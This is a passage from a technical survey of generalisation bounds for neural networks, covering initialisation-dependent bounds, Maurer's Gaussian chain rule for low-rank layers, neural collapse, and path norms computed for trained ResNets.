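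Standard peeling works only if the norm limit is centred at zero, because it uses the ReLU's positive homogeneity to factor out the norm of each row and then moves all the weight into the best row. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) gives this reliance on homogeneity as the reason the analysis of Golowich and colleagues can't measure norms from the initial weights.

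The choice of centre matters a great deal for wide networks. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, point out that an untrained network with random weights is a single function chosen independently of the data, so its generalisation gap is of order $1/\sqrt m$ at any width. But the Frobenius norm of each hidden layer grows like $\sqrt h$ under standard initialisation, so a bound based on the product of these norms gets worse with width even before training.

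They then measured how far training moves the weights, using networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance from the initial weights mostly stayed constant or fell as the width grew. It rose with the share of random labels and with the training set size $m$, growing roughly like $m^{0.25}$ to $m^{0.4}$ in the latter case. In a bound proportional to distance over $\sqrt m$, that growth cancels half or more of the benefit of extra data.

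If each square matrix in the example network with r = 100 had moved a Frobenius distance of 1 from its starting point, with the movement spread evenly across its rows, the covering bound would fall from 12 to 1.25. Centring the PAC-Bayes prior at the initial weights similarly lowers the PAC-Bayes bound. Nagarajan and Kolter estimate that this removes a factor of about $\sqrt h$, but the other factor of $\sqrt h$, which comes from the noise, remains. For networks without activations, they proved that limiting the distance from the initial weights gives a complexity independent of the width, up to logarithmic factors. They left the ReLU case open.

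The covering bound also depends somewhat on width, because the (2,1) norm can be $\sqrt h$ times as large for a given Frobenius distance. In *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, Magen and Shamir (2023) asked whether bounding the Frobenius distance alone could avoid this dependence. They studied functions f(Wx), where f is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function and W lies within Frobenius distance D of a reference matrix $W_0$. When $W_0 = 0$, the number of examples needed to bring the complexity below ε does not depend on the width, but it is roughly exponential in $(D/\varepsilon)^2$. For a single linear predictor, it is only of order $(D/\varepsilon)^2$.

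When $W_0$ is not zero, no finite number of samples is enough for all widths, even if the spectral norm of $W_0$ is tiny. The counterexample works like a lookup table. On a chosen set of $m$ inputs, $W_0x_i$ encodes the index $i$, and the change $W - W_0$ adds the same vector, which encodes all $m$ labels, to every output. The fixed function $f$ then returns the $i$-th label, so the class can produce any labelling. This is consistent with the covering bound because the code spreads a change of Frobenius norm 1 over $m$ rows. The row lengths can then add up to as much as $\sqrt m$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt m$ in the bound.

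In a related construction, f is convex and stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using one example at a time, provably learns from about $(D/\varepsilon)^2$ examples, although uniform convergence fails. The counterexamples also need an f that mixes all the units together. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation applied to each unit separately, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that depends on D and the spectral norm of $W_0$ but not on the width. This result doesn't cover the ReLU, which is not smooth.

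Lei and Xie removed the smoothness assumption for one hidden layer, at the cost of a logarithm of the width. Let $w_j$ be the input weights of hidden unit j, $w_j^{(0)}$ their initial values, and $v_j$ the unit's output weight. Up to logarithms, their complexity bound for a single output is

$$\frac{\|v\|}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\varphi\big(w_j^{(0)}\cdot x_i\big)^2} \;+\; \frac{B}{\sqrt m}\,\sup\sum_j |v_j|\,\big\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\big\|,$$

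where φ is the activation. The first term is the cost of fitting output weights to the initial, untrained hidden units. The second measures how far the hidden units have moved, with each distance weighted by the unit's influence on the output.

The proof handles the lack of homogeneity by dividing the change in each unit's output by the distance its weights have moved. It then sorts the possible weights into shells, each reaching twice as far from the starting point as the last. Within a shell, the rescaled changes have roughly the complexity of a linear predictor, and combining all shells and units adds only logarithmic overhead. A lower bound for ReLU networks with bounded Frobenius norms matches the result up to a logarithmic factor.

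Lei and Xie trained such networks to tell the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The widest had $2^{18}$ hidden units and more than 200 million weights. They compared bounds, including the covering bound and the PAC-Bayes bound, with all constants kept. Only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting, and it barely changed with width. The tasks were easy, though, and training was short. It stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. A bound below 1 also guarantees little with two equally common classes, since guessing at random gives an error rate of 0.5.

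## The Gaussian chain rule and networks with low-rank layers

Covering-number proofs avoid multiplying the Frobenius norms of the layers, partly because they introduce the noise only once, at the end. Maurer's chain rule separates the layers similarly but uses Gaussian complexity throughout. Pinto and colleagues used it to derive a bound in which the ranks of the layers add instead of multiplying. But the bound also contains an unspecified constant raised to the power of the depth, and with the values current proofs allow for that constant, it is looser than the peeling bound for most networks.

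### The chain rule

The contraction inequality covers a single fixed Lipschitz function applied to a class. In a network, however, training adjusts the top layer together with the layers below, so Maurer asked how to bound the complexity when both can vary.

Let Y be a finite set of vectors and let $G(Y) = \mathbb{E}\sup_{y\in Y}\, g\cdot y$, where g is a vector of independent standard normal variables. This is Gaussian complexity without the factor 1/m. For a network, each y lists everything the lower layers output on the whole sample, as one long vector. Let F be a finite class of functions on such vectors, such as the possible top layers, and let F(Y) contain every f(y). (The sizes of F and Y play no role, and their finiteness only avoids technicalities.) For any base point $y_0$ in Y, the chain rule is

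$$G(F(Y)) \;\le\; C_1\,\mathrm{Lip}(F)\,G(Y) \;+\; C_2\,D(Y)\,Q(F) \;+\; G(F(y_0)),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are universal constants.

The first term is the complexity from the lower layers. It depends on the top layer only through Lip(F), the largest Lipschitz constant in F.

The second term comes from the freedom to choose f. D(Y) is the diameter of Y, the largest distance between two of its vectors, and

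$$Q(F) = \sup_{y\ne y'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{g\cdot\big(f(y)-f(y')\big)}{\|y-y'\|}.$$

Maurer describes this quantity as a Gaussian average of Lipschitz quotients. For a fixed pair of vectors, it measures how well the change in f between them, divided by their distance, can fit noise. Q(F) is 0 if F contains only one function, because no other function can be chosen to fit the noise. For N functions, Q(F) is at most $\mathrm{Lip}(F)\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is about three times the Lipschitz constant when N = 100.

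The last term is the complexity of F at a single input. It can't be dropped, because the other two terms are zero when Y contains only $y_0$. When F contains a single function, the rule reduces to the contraction inequality apart from the constant $C_1$.

The complexities of the two parts are never multiplied together, because the upper part contributes only a Lipschitz constant to the first term and the lower part contributes only a diameter to the second. Maurer uses this to analyse T related tasks that share a representation but have separate top layers. With m examples per task, the term in the bound for learning the representation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mT}$, while the term for each task's top layer shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

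### How generic chaining proves it

The proof treats $X_y = \sup_f g\cdot f(y)$ as a random quantity that varies with y, and bounds its largest value over Y.

Take two vectors y and y′. The difference $X_y - X_{y'}$ is at most $\sup_f g\cdot(f(y)-f(y'))$, whose mean is at most $Q(F)\|y-y'\|$ by definition. As a function of the noise g, this supremum has Lipschitz constant at most $\mathrm{Lip}(F)\|y-y'\|$. A standard concentration inequality then says that it exceeds its mean by more than s with probability at most

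$$\exp\Big(-\frac{s^2}{2\,\mathrm{Lip}(F)^2\,\|y-y'\|^2}\Big).$$

So the differences behave like normal variables of size $\mathrm{Lip}(F)\|y-y'\|$, plus an offset proportional to Q(F).

Chaining extends this from pairs to the whole set. It connects $y_0$ to each y through a sequence of increasingly close approximations to y. Later steps are shorter, which offsets their larger number in the union bound. Dudley's integral uses the same radius everywhere in Y at each stage, whereas generic chaining adapts the partition to the shape of Y. The steps shrink geometrically, so the offsets add up to at most a constant times $D(Y)Q(F)$. The random parts add up to Lip(F) times a sum that depends only on the geometry of Y.

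The proof must still compare that sum with G(Y), which requires the majorizing measure theorem that Michel Talagrand proved in 1985. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) explains that, by this theorem, chaining suffices to explain the size of a Gaussian process. With the best partitions, the chaining sum is within a constant factor of G(Y). The proof can therefore replace the sum by a constant multiple of G(Y), and that constant contributes to $C_1$.

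Maurer calls the constants "rather large" and therefore regards the result as preliminary. Tracing them through his proof gives a value of $C_1$ above 130, although some of the steps are loose.

Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes*, proved a version of Maurer's rule for random signs. Deriving one from Maurer's rule through the general comparison between Gaussian and Rademacher complexity would add a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln m}$. The proof is difficult because a set can have low Rademacher complexity for two unrelated reasons, either because its Gaussian complexity is low or because the absolute values of each vector's entries have a small sum. A theorem of Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała says that every set with low Rademacher complexity splits into a part of each kind. Chu and Raginsky bound the second part directly from the Lipschitz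 property and apply chaining only to the first. Their rule has the same three terms as Maurer's, but with the diameter and the quotients taken over the first part instead of the original set.

### Separate noise for each output

Peeling tracks the length of a single noise sum, which is the same for rank-1 and full-rank layers. Pinto and colleagues instead give every output coordinate its own noise. For functions with h outputs, they define

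$$\hat G_S(F) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^h g_{ij}\, f_j(x_i).$$

For a linear layer $x\mapsto Wx$, this double sum multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of the noise matrix $N = \frac1m\sum_i g_i x_i^{\top}$ and adds up the results. If W has spectral norm at most s and rank at most r, the largest possible value is s times the sum of the r largest singular values of N. A rank-1 matrix can match only one direction of the noise, while a full-rank matrix can match all of them. The paper uses a simpler upper bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

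$$\hat G_S \;\le\; B\,\|W\|_F\sqrt{\frac hm} \;\le\; B\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{rh}{m}}.$$

Suppose h = 100, s = 1, m = 50,000, and the inputs have norm 1 and are spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The exact complexity is about 0.009 for rank 1, 0.08 for rank 10 and 0.38 for rank 100, and the corresponding upper bounds are 0.045, 0.14 and 0.45. The norm-based complexity is 0.0045 for all three ranks.

For a deep linear network, one can multiply the matrices into a single matrix, so only the smallest rank matters, as in the linear calculation above. ReLUs between the layers prevent this, so the proof needs the Gaussian chain rule.

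Applying contraction to a loss that acts on whole output vectors turns the coordinate-wise complexity into a guarantee. Pinto and colleagues state the resulting factor as $\sqrt{\pi\rho}$ for a loss with Lipschitz constant ρ, but Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that the contraction step gives a factor proportional to ρ. The difference matters for margin losses, where ρ is of order 1/γ for margin γ. At γ = 0.1, the square root understates the dependence on the margin about threefold.

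### The recursion

Let layer $i$ have spectral norm at most $s_i$, rank at most $r_i$ and $h_i$ outputs, and let $S_i = s_1\cdots s_i$. Let $\hat G_i$ be the coordinate-wise complexity of the first $i$ layers, measured before layer $i$'s ReLU is applied. The linear calculation gives $\hat G_1 \le B s_1\sqrt{r_1h_1/m}$.

To add layer i, first apply the ReLU to the layers below. Gaussian contraction allows this without a factor of 2. Then use the chain rule with $W_i$ as the upper part:

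- The Lipschitz constant of the layer is at most $s_i$.
- The average of quotients is at most $\|W_i\|_F\sqrt{h_i}$, and so at most $s_i\sqrt{r_ih_i}$. The proof is the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as for a single linear layer, applied to the difference between two sets of outputs.
- The base-point term vanishes if $y_0$ is the all-zero output, which the class contains because all the weights may be zero.

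That leaves the diameter. Pinto and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network acts on each input as a product of matrices, with diagonal matrices of zeros and ones in between. The rank of this product is at most the smallest rank among the layers. Two matrices with rank at most r and spectral norm at most S differ by at most $2S\sqrt{2r}$ in Frobenius norm, so the outputs on the whole sample differ by at most

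$$2\,S_{i-1}\,B\sqrt m\,\cdot\sqrt{2\min_{j<i} r_j}.$$

They present this lemma as the key to their result, but its rank factor is unnecessary. No output on an input x is longer than $S_{i-1}\|x\|$, so two outputs can differ by at most twice that. Toure and Stephens use this simpler argument and get a diameter of at most $2S_{i-1}B\sqrt m$, with no rank in it. The recursion is then

$$\hat G_i \;\le\; C_1\,s_i\,\hat G_{i-1} \;+\; 2C_2\,B\,S_i\sqrt{\frac{r_ih_i}{m}}.$$

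Dividing by $S_i$ removes the spectral norms from both terms, and applying the recursion at every layer gives

$$\hat G_L \;\le\; \frac{B\,S_L}{\sqrt m}\Big(C_1^{L-1}\sqrt{r_1h_1} + 2C_2\sum_{i=2}^{L}C_1^{L-i}\sqrt{r_ih_i}\Big).$$

Each rank appears only in its own layer's term, and the layers above multiply that term by their spectral norms and by $C_1$. In peeling, the layers above multiply it by their Frobenius norms, and each layer adds another factor of $\sqrt r$.

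With their larger diameter, Pinto and colleagues state the result as a bound of order

$$C_1^L\, B\,\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|\; \frac{L\,r\sqrt h}{\sqrt m}.$$

The smaller diameter replaces $r\sqrt h$ with $\sqrt{rh}$. The factor $L$ is the number of terms in the sum, and those terms would be about equal if $C_1$ were 1.

Toure and Stephens needed this result for Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of many networks with random weights. An average of low-rank networks is usually not a low-rank network. But for any fixed noise, an average of functions can't correlate with the noise better than the best of those functions, so averaging leaves the complexity of the class unchanged. The bound therefore also holds for Bayesian networks, provided every random draw of the weights satisfies the spectral limits.

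### Setting the constant aside

If all spectral norms are 1 and we ignore $C_1^L$, we can compare $L r\sqrt h$ for the chain rule with $\sqrt L\,r^{L/2}$ for peeling. With L = 10, h = 100 and rank r = 10 in every layer, the chain rule gives 1,000 and peeling gives 316,000. At r = 100, they give 10,000 and 32 billion. For this depth and width, peeling gives the smaller value only when the rank is 1 or 2.

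The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds grow like $L^{3/2}\sqrt{rh}$ for such layers, so the bound of Pinto and colleagues improves on them when the rank is smaller than the depth. With the smaller diameter, the chain-rule bound improves on them by a factor of $\sqrt L$ at any rank.

The chain-rule bound still contains the product of the spectral norms, as the covering bound does.

### The factor $C_1^L$

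Ledent and colleagues suggest that $C_1$ is at least 11 "at an absolute minimum", based on the theorems used to derive it. If $C_1 = 11$, each additional layer of rank $r$ and spectral norm 1 multiplies the chain-rule bound by 11 and the peeling bound by $\sqrt r$, apart from the slow growth of $\sqrt L$. At large depth, the chain rule gives a smaller bound only if $\sqrt r > 11$, so $r$ must exceed 121. With $C_1 = 130$, as in Maurer's printed proof, the rank would have to exceed 16,900.

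The example network has width 100, so its rank cannot reach 121. The first term of the closed form alone, $C_1^{9}\sqrt{rh/m}$, is about a billion for r = 100 and 330 million for r = 10. The peeling bound is 50 times smaller than this term for r = 100 and 500,000 times smaller for r = 10.

In wider networks, the first chain-rule term can fall below the peeling bound, but the chain-rule bound is still too large to be useful. If all the square layers have width and rank 1,000, the term is smaller than the peeling bound from seven layers on. At seven layers, it is about 8 million, compared with 18 million for peeling.

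Pinto and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conjecture that the factor is an artefact of the proof. They point out that later work removed the factor $2^L$ from the 2015 peeling bound. Toure and Stephens's 2026 version still has an exponential constant, and they repeat the conjecture.

Other proofs avoid the exponential constant in the chain-rule bound of Pinto and colleagues. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, had already published a bound of order $\sqrt{Lrh/m}$, up to logarithms, for layers of rank r and spectral norm 1. Ledent and colleagues also avoid the constant by using covering numbers. When the inputs and spectral norms are of order 1, their bound requires about $L^2rh$ examples up to logarithms, while the chain-rule bound requires $C_1^{2L}L^2r^2h$. However, the chain rule gives a complexity bound that has no logarithms,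 which Ledent and colleagues note could be an advantage for shallow networks.

A covering argument shows why no exponential is needed. About $(2h+1)r$ numbers describe the singular values and singular vectors of an h × h matrix of rank r, so $(9/\delta)^{(2h+1)r}$ balls of spectral-norm radius δ are enough to cover all such matrices with spectral norm at most 1. When the inputs have norm at most 1, an error of at most ε/L in each layer changes the network's output by at most ε. The logarithm of the network's covering number is therefore at most $L(2h+1)r\ln(9L/\varepsilon)$, and Dudley's integral gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{Lhr\ln L/m}$. With the usual constant of 12 in front of the integral, this gives about 17 for the example network when r = 10. When r = 100, covering the full matrices directly gives about 34.

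| Bound on the example network | r = 100 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues, Theorem 1 | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 670 |
| Pinto and colleagues, without $C_1^L$ or other constants | 45 | 4.5 |
| The same with the smaller diameter | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| First chain-rule term alone, with $C_1 = 11$ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
| Li and colleagues, without constants or logarithms | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Direct covering calculation, with constants | 34 | 17 |

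The covering bound is still vacuous, but it is more than ten million times smaller than the first chain-rule term. It converts covering numbers into a complexity bound only once, for the whole network. The chain rule has to convert the Gaussian complexity of the lower layers into a chaining sum and back at every layer, losing a constant factor each time. Even $C_1 = 2$ would bring back the exponential growth of the 2015 peeling bound, so a better constant helps only if it is very close to 1. Contraction for a single function shows that $C_1$ can't be below 1.

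### Neural collapse

Pinto and colleagues also connect low rank to neural collapse, which researchers have observed in the top layers of trained classifiers. The representations of each class's training examples concentrate around the class mean, and the class means spread out symmetrically. Collapse can also occur in intermediate layers, whose weight matrices then have a rank of one less than the number of classes, so a rank of 1 when there are two classes.

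Golowich and colleagues had to replace one layer by a rank-1 matrix before they could treat everything above it as a Lipschitz function of a single number. Here training supplies the rank-1 layer, and their theorem on such compositions applies directly. Its factor of $\ln^{3/2} m$ is about 36 at m = 50,000, but Chu and Raginsky removed it. Let the lower part be the network up to and including the rank-1 layer. If its output is never larger than b in absolute value and the upper layers have Lipschitz constant at most Λ, the complexity of the whole network is at most a constant times

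$$\Lambda\Big(\frac{b}{\sqrt m} + \hat R_S(\text{lower part})\Big).$$

The depth, width and Frobenius norms of the upper layers no longer appear, but their spectral norms still do, because the available bound on Λ is their product.

Suppose the fourth matrix of the example network has rank 1 and spectral norm 1, and the other square matrices have r = 100. Peeling all ten layers gives a bound of 2.1 million. Peeling only the first four instead gives 15, and the six layers above add only the constant. If the other square matrices have r = 10, the same change lowers the bound from 211 to 0.47. This argument doesn't use the chain-rule recursion, so $C_1^L$ does not appear.

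The saving depends on where the collapse begins. If only the top layers collapse, most of the Frobenius norms stay in the bound. With r = 100 and a rank-1 matrix only at the ninth layer, peeling the first nine layers still gives about two million.

The argument also weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. With ten classes the collapsed rank is 9, so the upper layers compute a function of nine numbers instead of one. Chu and Raginsky show that the term for allowing every Lipschitz function of k numbers shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ for k = 1 but only like $m^{-1/k}$ for k above 2, with a constant that depends on k. At m = 50,000, these rates are 0.0045 for k = 1 and 0.30 for k = 9, and halving the second would take 512 times as much data. For ten classes, keeping some information about the upper layers is therefore better than allowing every Lipschitz function in their place.

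## Path norms, which constrain all layers together

The covering and chain-rule bounds still measure each layer separately and multiply the spectral norms. A path norm is a single number for the whole network that also reflects how the weights in different layers combine.

### Adding up the paths

A path through a network starts at one input coordinate, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path, then add up these products over all paths. The sum is the path norm φ, which Neyshabur and colleagues introduced in the same 2015 paper as their peeling bound. For a layered network with one output,

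$$\varphi = |W_L|\,|W_{L-1}|\cdots|W_1|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values and **1** is a column of ones. Take the two-layer network

$$f(x) = 2\,[x_1 - 2x_2]_+ + \tfrac14\,[12x_2]_+.$$

Its first hidden unit lies on two paths, with products 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. The second unit adds one path with product ¼ × 12 = 3, so φ = 9.

The example network has 10²⁰ paths, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) puts the number for ResNet18 at around 10⁵³. The formula can be computed without listing them, by making every weight positive and running the network once on an input of all ones.

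Now divide the second unit's incoming weight by 4 and multiply its outgoing weight by 4. The second term becomes $[3x_2]_+$, which is the same function because the ReLU is positive-homogeneous. Every path through the unit gains a factor of 4 and a factor of ¼, so φ stays the same. The layer norms do change:

| Quantity | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 9 | 9 |
| Product of the layers' largest row sums | 27 | 9 |
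| Product of Frobenius norms | 24.6 | 8.4 |

A row sum is the sum of the absolute weights entering a unit. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change these products, but rescaling single units can make them arbitrarily large without changing the function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. One remedy it proposes is to take the smallest bound over all rescalings. Another is to compare distributions over the path products and the signs of the weights, instead of over the weights themselves.

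The path norm never exceeds the product of the largest row sums, and Neyshabur and colleagues proved that a suitable rescaling makes the two equal, as in the table. Without rescaling, the product can be arbitrarily larger than the path norm. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the path norm is zero while the product of the layer norms grows like M². Two hidden units are enough to build such a network. One has incoming weight M and outgoing weight 0, and the other has incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight M. Every path includes a zero weight, so the path norm and the output are always zero, but each layer has norm M.

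Because the path norm uses absolute values, it bounds how much the output can change even in a network with ReLUs. The network from the earlier section that computes |x|/2 has matrices whose product is zero, but its path norm is 1. A ReLU network's output is a sum over the paths whose units are all active, and each path contributes the product of its signed weights times its input coordinate. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the output therefore changes by at most φε.

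### Peeling with a single constraint

Rescaling also lets us peel a network when only its path norm is bounded. Because the example network's inputs have bounded Euclidean length, we use a variant of the path norm, $\varphi_E$, in which each first-layer unit contributes the Euclidean length of its incoming weights instead of the sum of their absolute values. This variant is never larger than φ.

We can rescale the hidden units in order, from the first layer upwards, by dividing each unit's incoming weights by their size (Euclidean length in the first layer, sum of absolute values in later ones) and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Every hidden unit then has incoming weights of size 1, except units whose incoming weights are all zero, which we can delete. This moves all the scale into the last row, whose absolute weights add up to $\varphi_E$.

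The exponential argument of Golowich and colleagues then works as before, with a factor of $\varphi_E$ from the last row. Once contraction has removed a unit's ReLU, its noise sum is no larger than the largest one among the units below it, because its incoming weights have absolute sum 1. No further norm appears at any layer, and the result is

$$\hat R_S \;\le\; \frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2L\ln 2}+1\big)\,\varphi_E}{\sqrt m}.$$

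This bound is Theorem 1 with $\varphi_E$ in place of the product of Frobenius norms. Taking absolute values leaves a matrix's Frobenius norm unchanged, so $\varphi_E$ is at most the product of those norms and the bound is never worse. Peeling therefore doesn't require a separate limit on each layer. The choice of limits only determines which quantity appears in the final bound.

The link to weight decay also holds. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows that a ReLU network whose squared weights add up to at most L has a path norm of at most 1, when first-layer weights are measured by their Euclidean length.

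### Skip connections and max-pooling

Real image classifiers are more complicated than a simple stack of layers. In a ResNet, skip connections carry a layer's output past the next few layers, so units at the same distance from the output can be at different distances from the input. Max-pooling units output the largest of several inputs. The toolkit of Gonon and colleagues extends the path norm and the peeling argument to such networks.

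With no layers to remove, the proof works backwards from the outputs. After d steps it has reduced the problem to the largest noise sum among all units from which some path of d connections leads to an output. Input coordinates among these units need no further reduction, so the proof sets them aside and groups the remaining units by activation. The ReLU group contributes a factor of 2, as before, each kind of pooling adds another 2, and units without an activation add 1. With P kinds of pooling, the factor per step is therefore 3 + 2P instead of 2, which matters little inside a logarithm.

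Ordinary contraction can't remove a max-pooling unit, because the maximum is a function of several numbers. The new contraction lemma replaces the single random sign in front of the maximum with a separate sign for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_t G\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i \max_w t_{iw}\Big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sup_t G\Big(\sum_i\sum_w \sigma_{iw}\,t_{iw}\Big)$$

for every convex, non-decreasing G. It is enough to treat one example at a time. Averaging over its sign leaves two terms, one containing $\max_w t_w$ and the other $-\max_w s_w$, for two possible lists of inputs t and s. Pick the position w at which t is largest. Then $\max t = t_w$ and $-\max s \le -s_w$, so one position can stand in for the maximum in both terms. The other positions, with their own random signs, add zero on average, and by Jensen's inequality adding them can only increase the average of a convex function. The lemma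 also covers units that output the k-th largest input.

The separate signs multiply the number of noise sums by up to K at each step, where K is the number of inputs to a pooling unit. For a loss with Lipschitz constant ρ, n input coordinates of size at most B (with B ≥ 1), k outputs and path norm at most φ, the theorem bounds the expected generalisation gap by

$$\frac{4\rho B\,\varphi}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{L\ln\big((3+2P)K\big) + \ln\Big(\frac{3+2P}{1+P}\,nk\Big)}.$$

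A bias counts as a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, but pooling units can't have a bias. The theorem doesn't cover attention layers. The 2015 path-norm bound had a factor of $2^L$. Andrew Barron and Jason Klusowski reduced this factor to about $\sqrt L$ in 2019, but only for fully connected networks with one output.

### Path norms of trained ResNets

This generality let Gonon and colleagues compute the bound for standard networks trained on ImageNet, with 1,268,355 training images. Apart from the path norm and the loss, the rest of the formula is small, at 0.088 for ResNet18 and 0.23 for ResNet152. A sharper treatment of pooling lowers these values to 0.060 and 0.13. An informative bound for ResNet18 would need a path norm of about 10 or less.

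The path norm of the pretrained ResNet18 was 1.3 × 10³⁰. For the four deeper networks, the calculation exceeded the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about 3 × 10³⁸. The largest margin on the training images was only about 30, which is far too small to offset path norms of this size in the bound.

Pruning greatly reduced the path norm. In each round, the researchers removed the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights in every convolutional layer of a ResNet18 (10 per cent in the final layer), reset the others to their values early in training, and trained again. After 19 rounds, about 1.4 per cent of the convolutional weights were left and the path norm had fallen to about 10¹⁷, which still left the network some 16 orders of magnitude from a useful guarantee. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the original, so good accuracy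 doesn't require a path norm of 10³⁰. These figures come from a single training run.

The path products can also be combined with other norms. For ResNet18, their 2-norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, was only 250, and their 4-norm was 0.0000072. Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds in terms of such norms. But the 2015 paper of Neyshabur and colleagues shows that in networks with more than two layers, a limit on the 2-norm can't control complexity unless the width is limited as well. If a unit is replaced by H identical copies and the outgoing weights are divided by H, the function stays the same. So does φ, because each path splits into H paths with 1/H of the original product. But the 2-norm of those paths shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The 2-norm also grew with depth, reaching 8.9 × 10¹⁰ for the 152-layer ResNet.

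Training could also aim for a small path norm directly. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) adapted gradient descent so that rescaling a network's units doesn't affect training. On four image datasets, the resulting networks sometimes generalised considerably better than those trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, though slightly worse on CIFAR-100. These networks had only two hidden layers. Gonon and colleagues consider it an open question whether path-norm regularisation can produce an accurate deep network with an informative bound.

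### Identity layers and Hadamard layers

Like the 1-norm version of peeling, the path norm depends on how weight is distributed within each row, which helps explain the large values for trained networks. Suppose first that every square layer of the example network with r = 100 is the identity matrix. Each input coordinate then has only one path with a non-zero product, and φ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the last row. Since that row has Euclidean length 1, φ lies between 1 and 10.

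Suppose instead that every square layer is a Hadamard matrix divided by 10. A Hadamard matrix has entries of +1 and −1 and mutually perpendicular rows, so after the division every singular value is 1, just as for the identity. But each row now has 100 entries of size 0.1, whose absolute values sum to 10. Nine such layers and a last row with equal entries give φ = 10¹⁰. All units are already balanced, so no rescaling improves any layer's row sums.

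| Square layers and last row | φ | $\varphi_E$ | Path bound | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, one non-zero entry | 1 | 1 | 0.021 | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| Identity, equal entries | 10 | 10 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| Random orthogonal, random | 1 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| Hadamard, equal entries | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |

The path bound ranges from a useful guarantee to no improvement on Theorem 1. Typical dense matrices behave much more like the Hadamard matrix than like the identity. In a random orthogonal matrix of this size, the absolute values of the entries in each row sum to about 8, so the product over ten layers is about a billion.

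A Hadamard layer preserves the length of its input because positive and negative terms largely cancel. The path norm sums absolute values, so it doesn't reflect this cancellation. It also counts every path as active, although ReLUs switch many of them off and a max-pooling unit passes on only one of its inputs.

A sharper proof for the same class could lower the bound by at most a factor of about 13, because the class again includes the single-unit chains that make Theorem 1 nearly tight.

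Random initial weights already give a deep network a huge path norm, so it might help to measure the distance from initialisation instead. Lei and Xie's bound for networks with one hidden layer includes a path norm of this kind, which in their experiments could be substantially smaller than the ordinary path norm.

Sharing features between units also does not lower the path norm. If a hidden unit feeds several units above it, giving each of them a private copy leaves φ unchanged. Repeating this turns the network into a tree in which no hidden unit has more than one outgoing connection. Neyshabur and colleagues remark that this seems to conflict with a main attraction of deep networks, whose lower layers are supposed to compute features that many higher units share.

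### The functions that a path norm allows

A path norm belongs to a particular set of weights, but the smallest path norm among all networks that compute a function belongs to the function itself. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* builds a theory on this idea. Its first class, $\mathcal B_1$, consists of linear functions (plus a constant) with limited weights. Each later class $\mathcal B_L$ contains the sums

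$$\sum_k v_k\,\sigma_{s_k}(f_k), \qquad f_k\in\mathcal B_{L-1},\quad \sum_k|v_k|\le 1,$$

and their limits, where $\sigma_s(t) = \sigma(st)/s$ for an activation σ and any scale s > 0. There is no limit on the number of terms, so the networks may be infinitely wide. The norm of a function is the factor by which one must enlarge $\mathcal B_L$ to include it, and the path norm of any network computing the function is an upper bound on it.

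For the ReLU, the scale s makes no difference because $[st]_+/s = [t]_+$. Other activations change shape with s. Including every scale lets the theory cover networks with arbitrary weights and activations such as tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, even though one can't rescale their units freely. (*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) likewise uses a modified path norm to obtain results for general Lipschitz activations.)

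For the ReLU, exponential peeling bounds the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal B_L$ by

$$2C\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(n+1)}{m}},$$

where n is the input dimension and C depends on the sizes of the inputs and the first-layer weights. For activations that change shape, the proof must also approximate the infinite range of scales by a finite list at every layer. If the activation has Lipschitz constant at most 1, as tanh does, this adds only logarithmic factors to the $\sqrt L$. With a larger constant, errors grow as they pass through the layers, the lists must be finer, and the factor becomes L. In that case the bound also contains a product of Lipschitz constants. GELU has a constant of about 1.13, so the product is about 3 for ten layers but 160,000 for a hundred.

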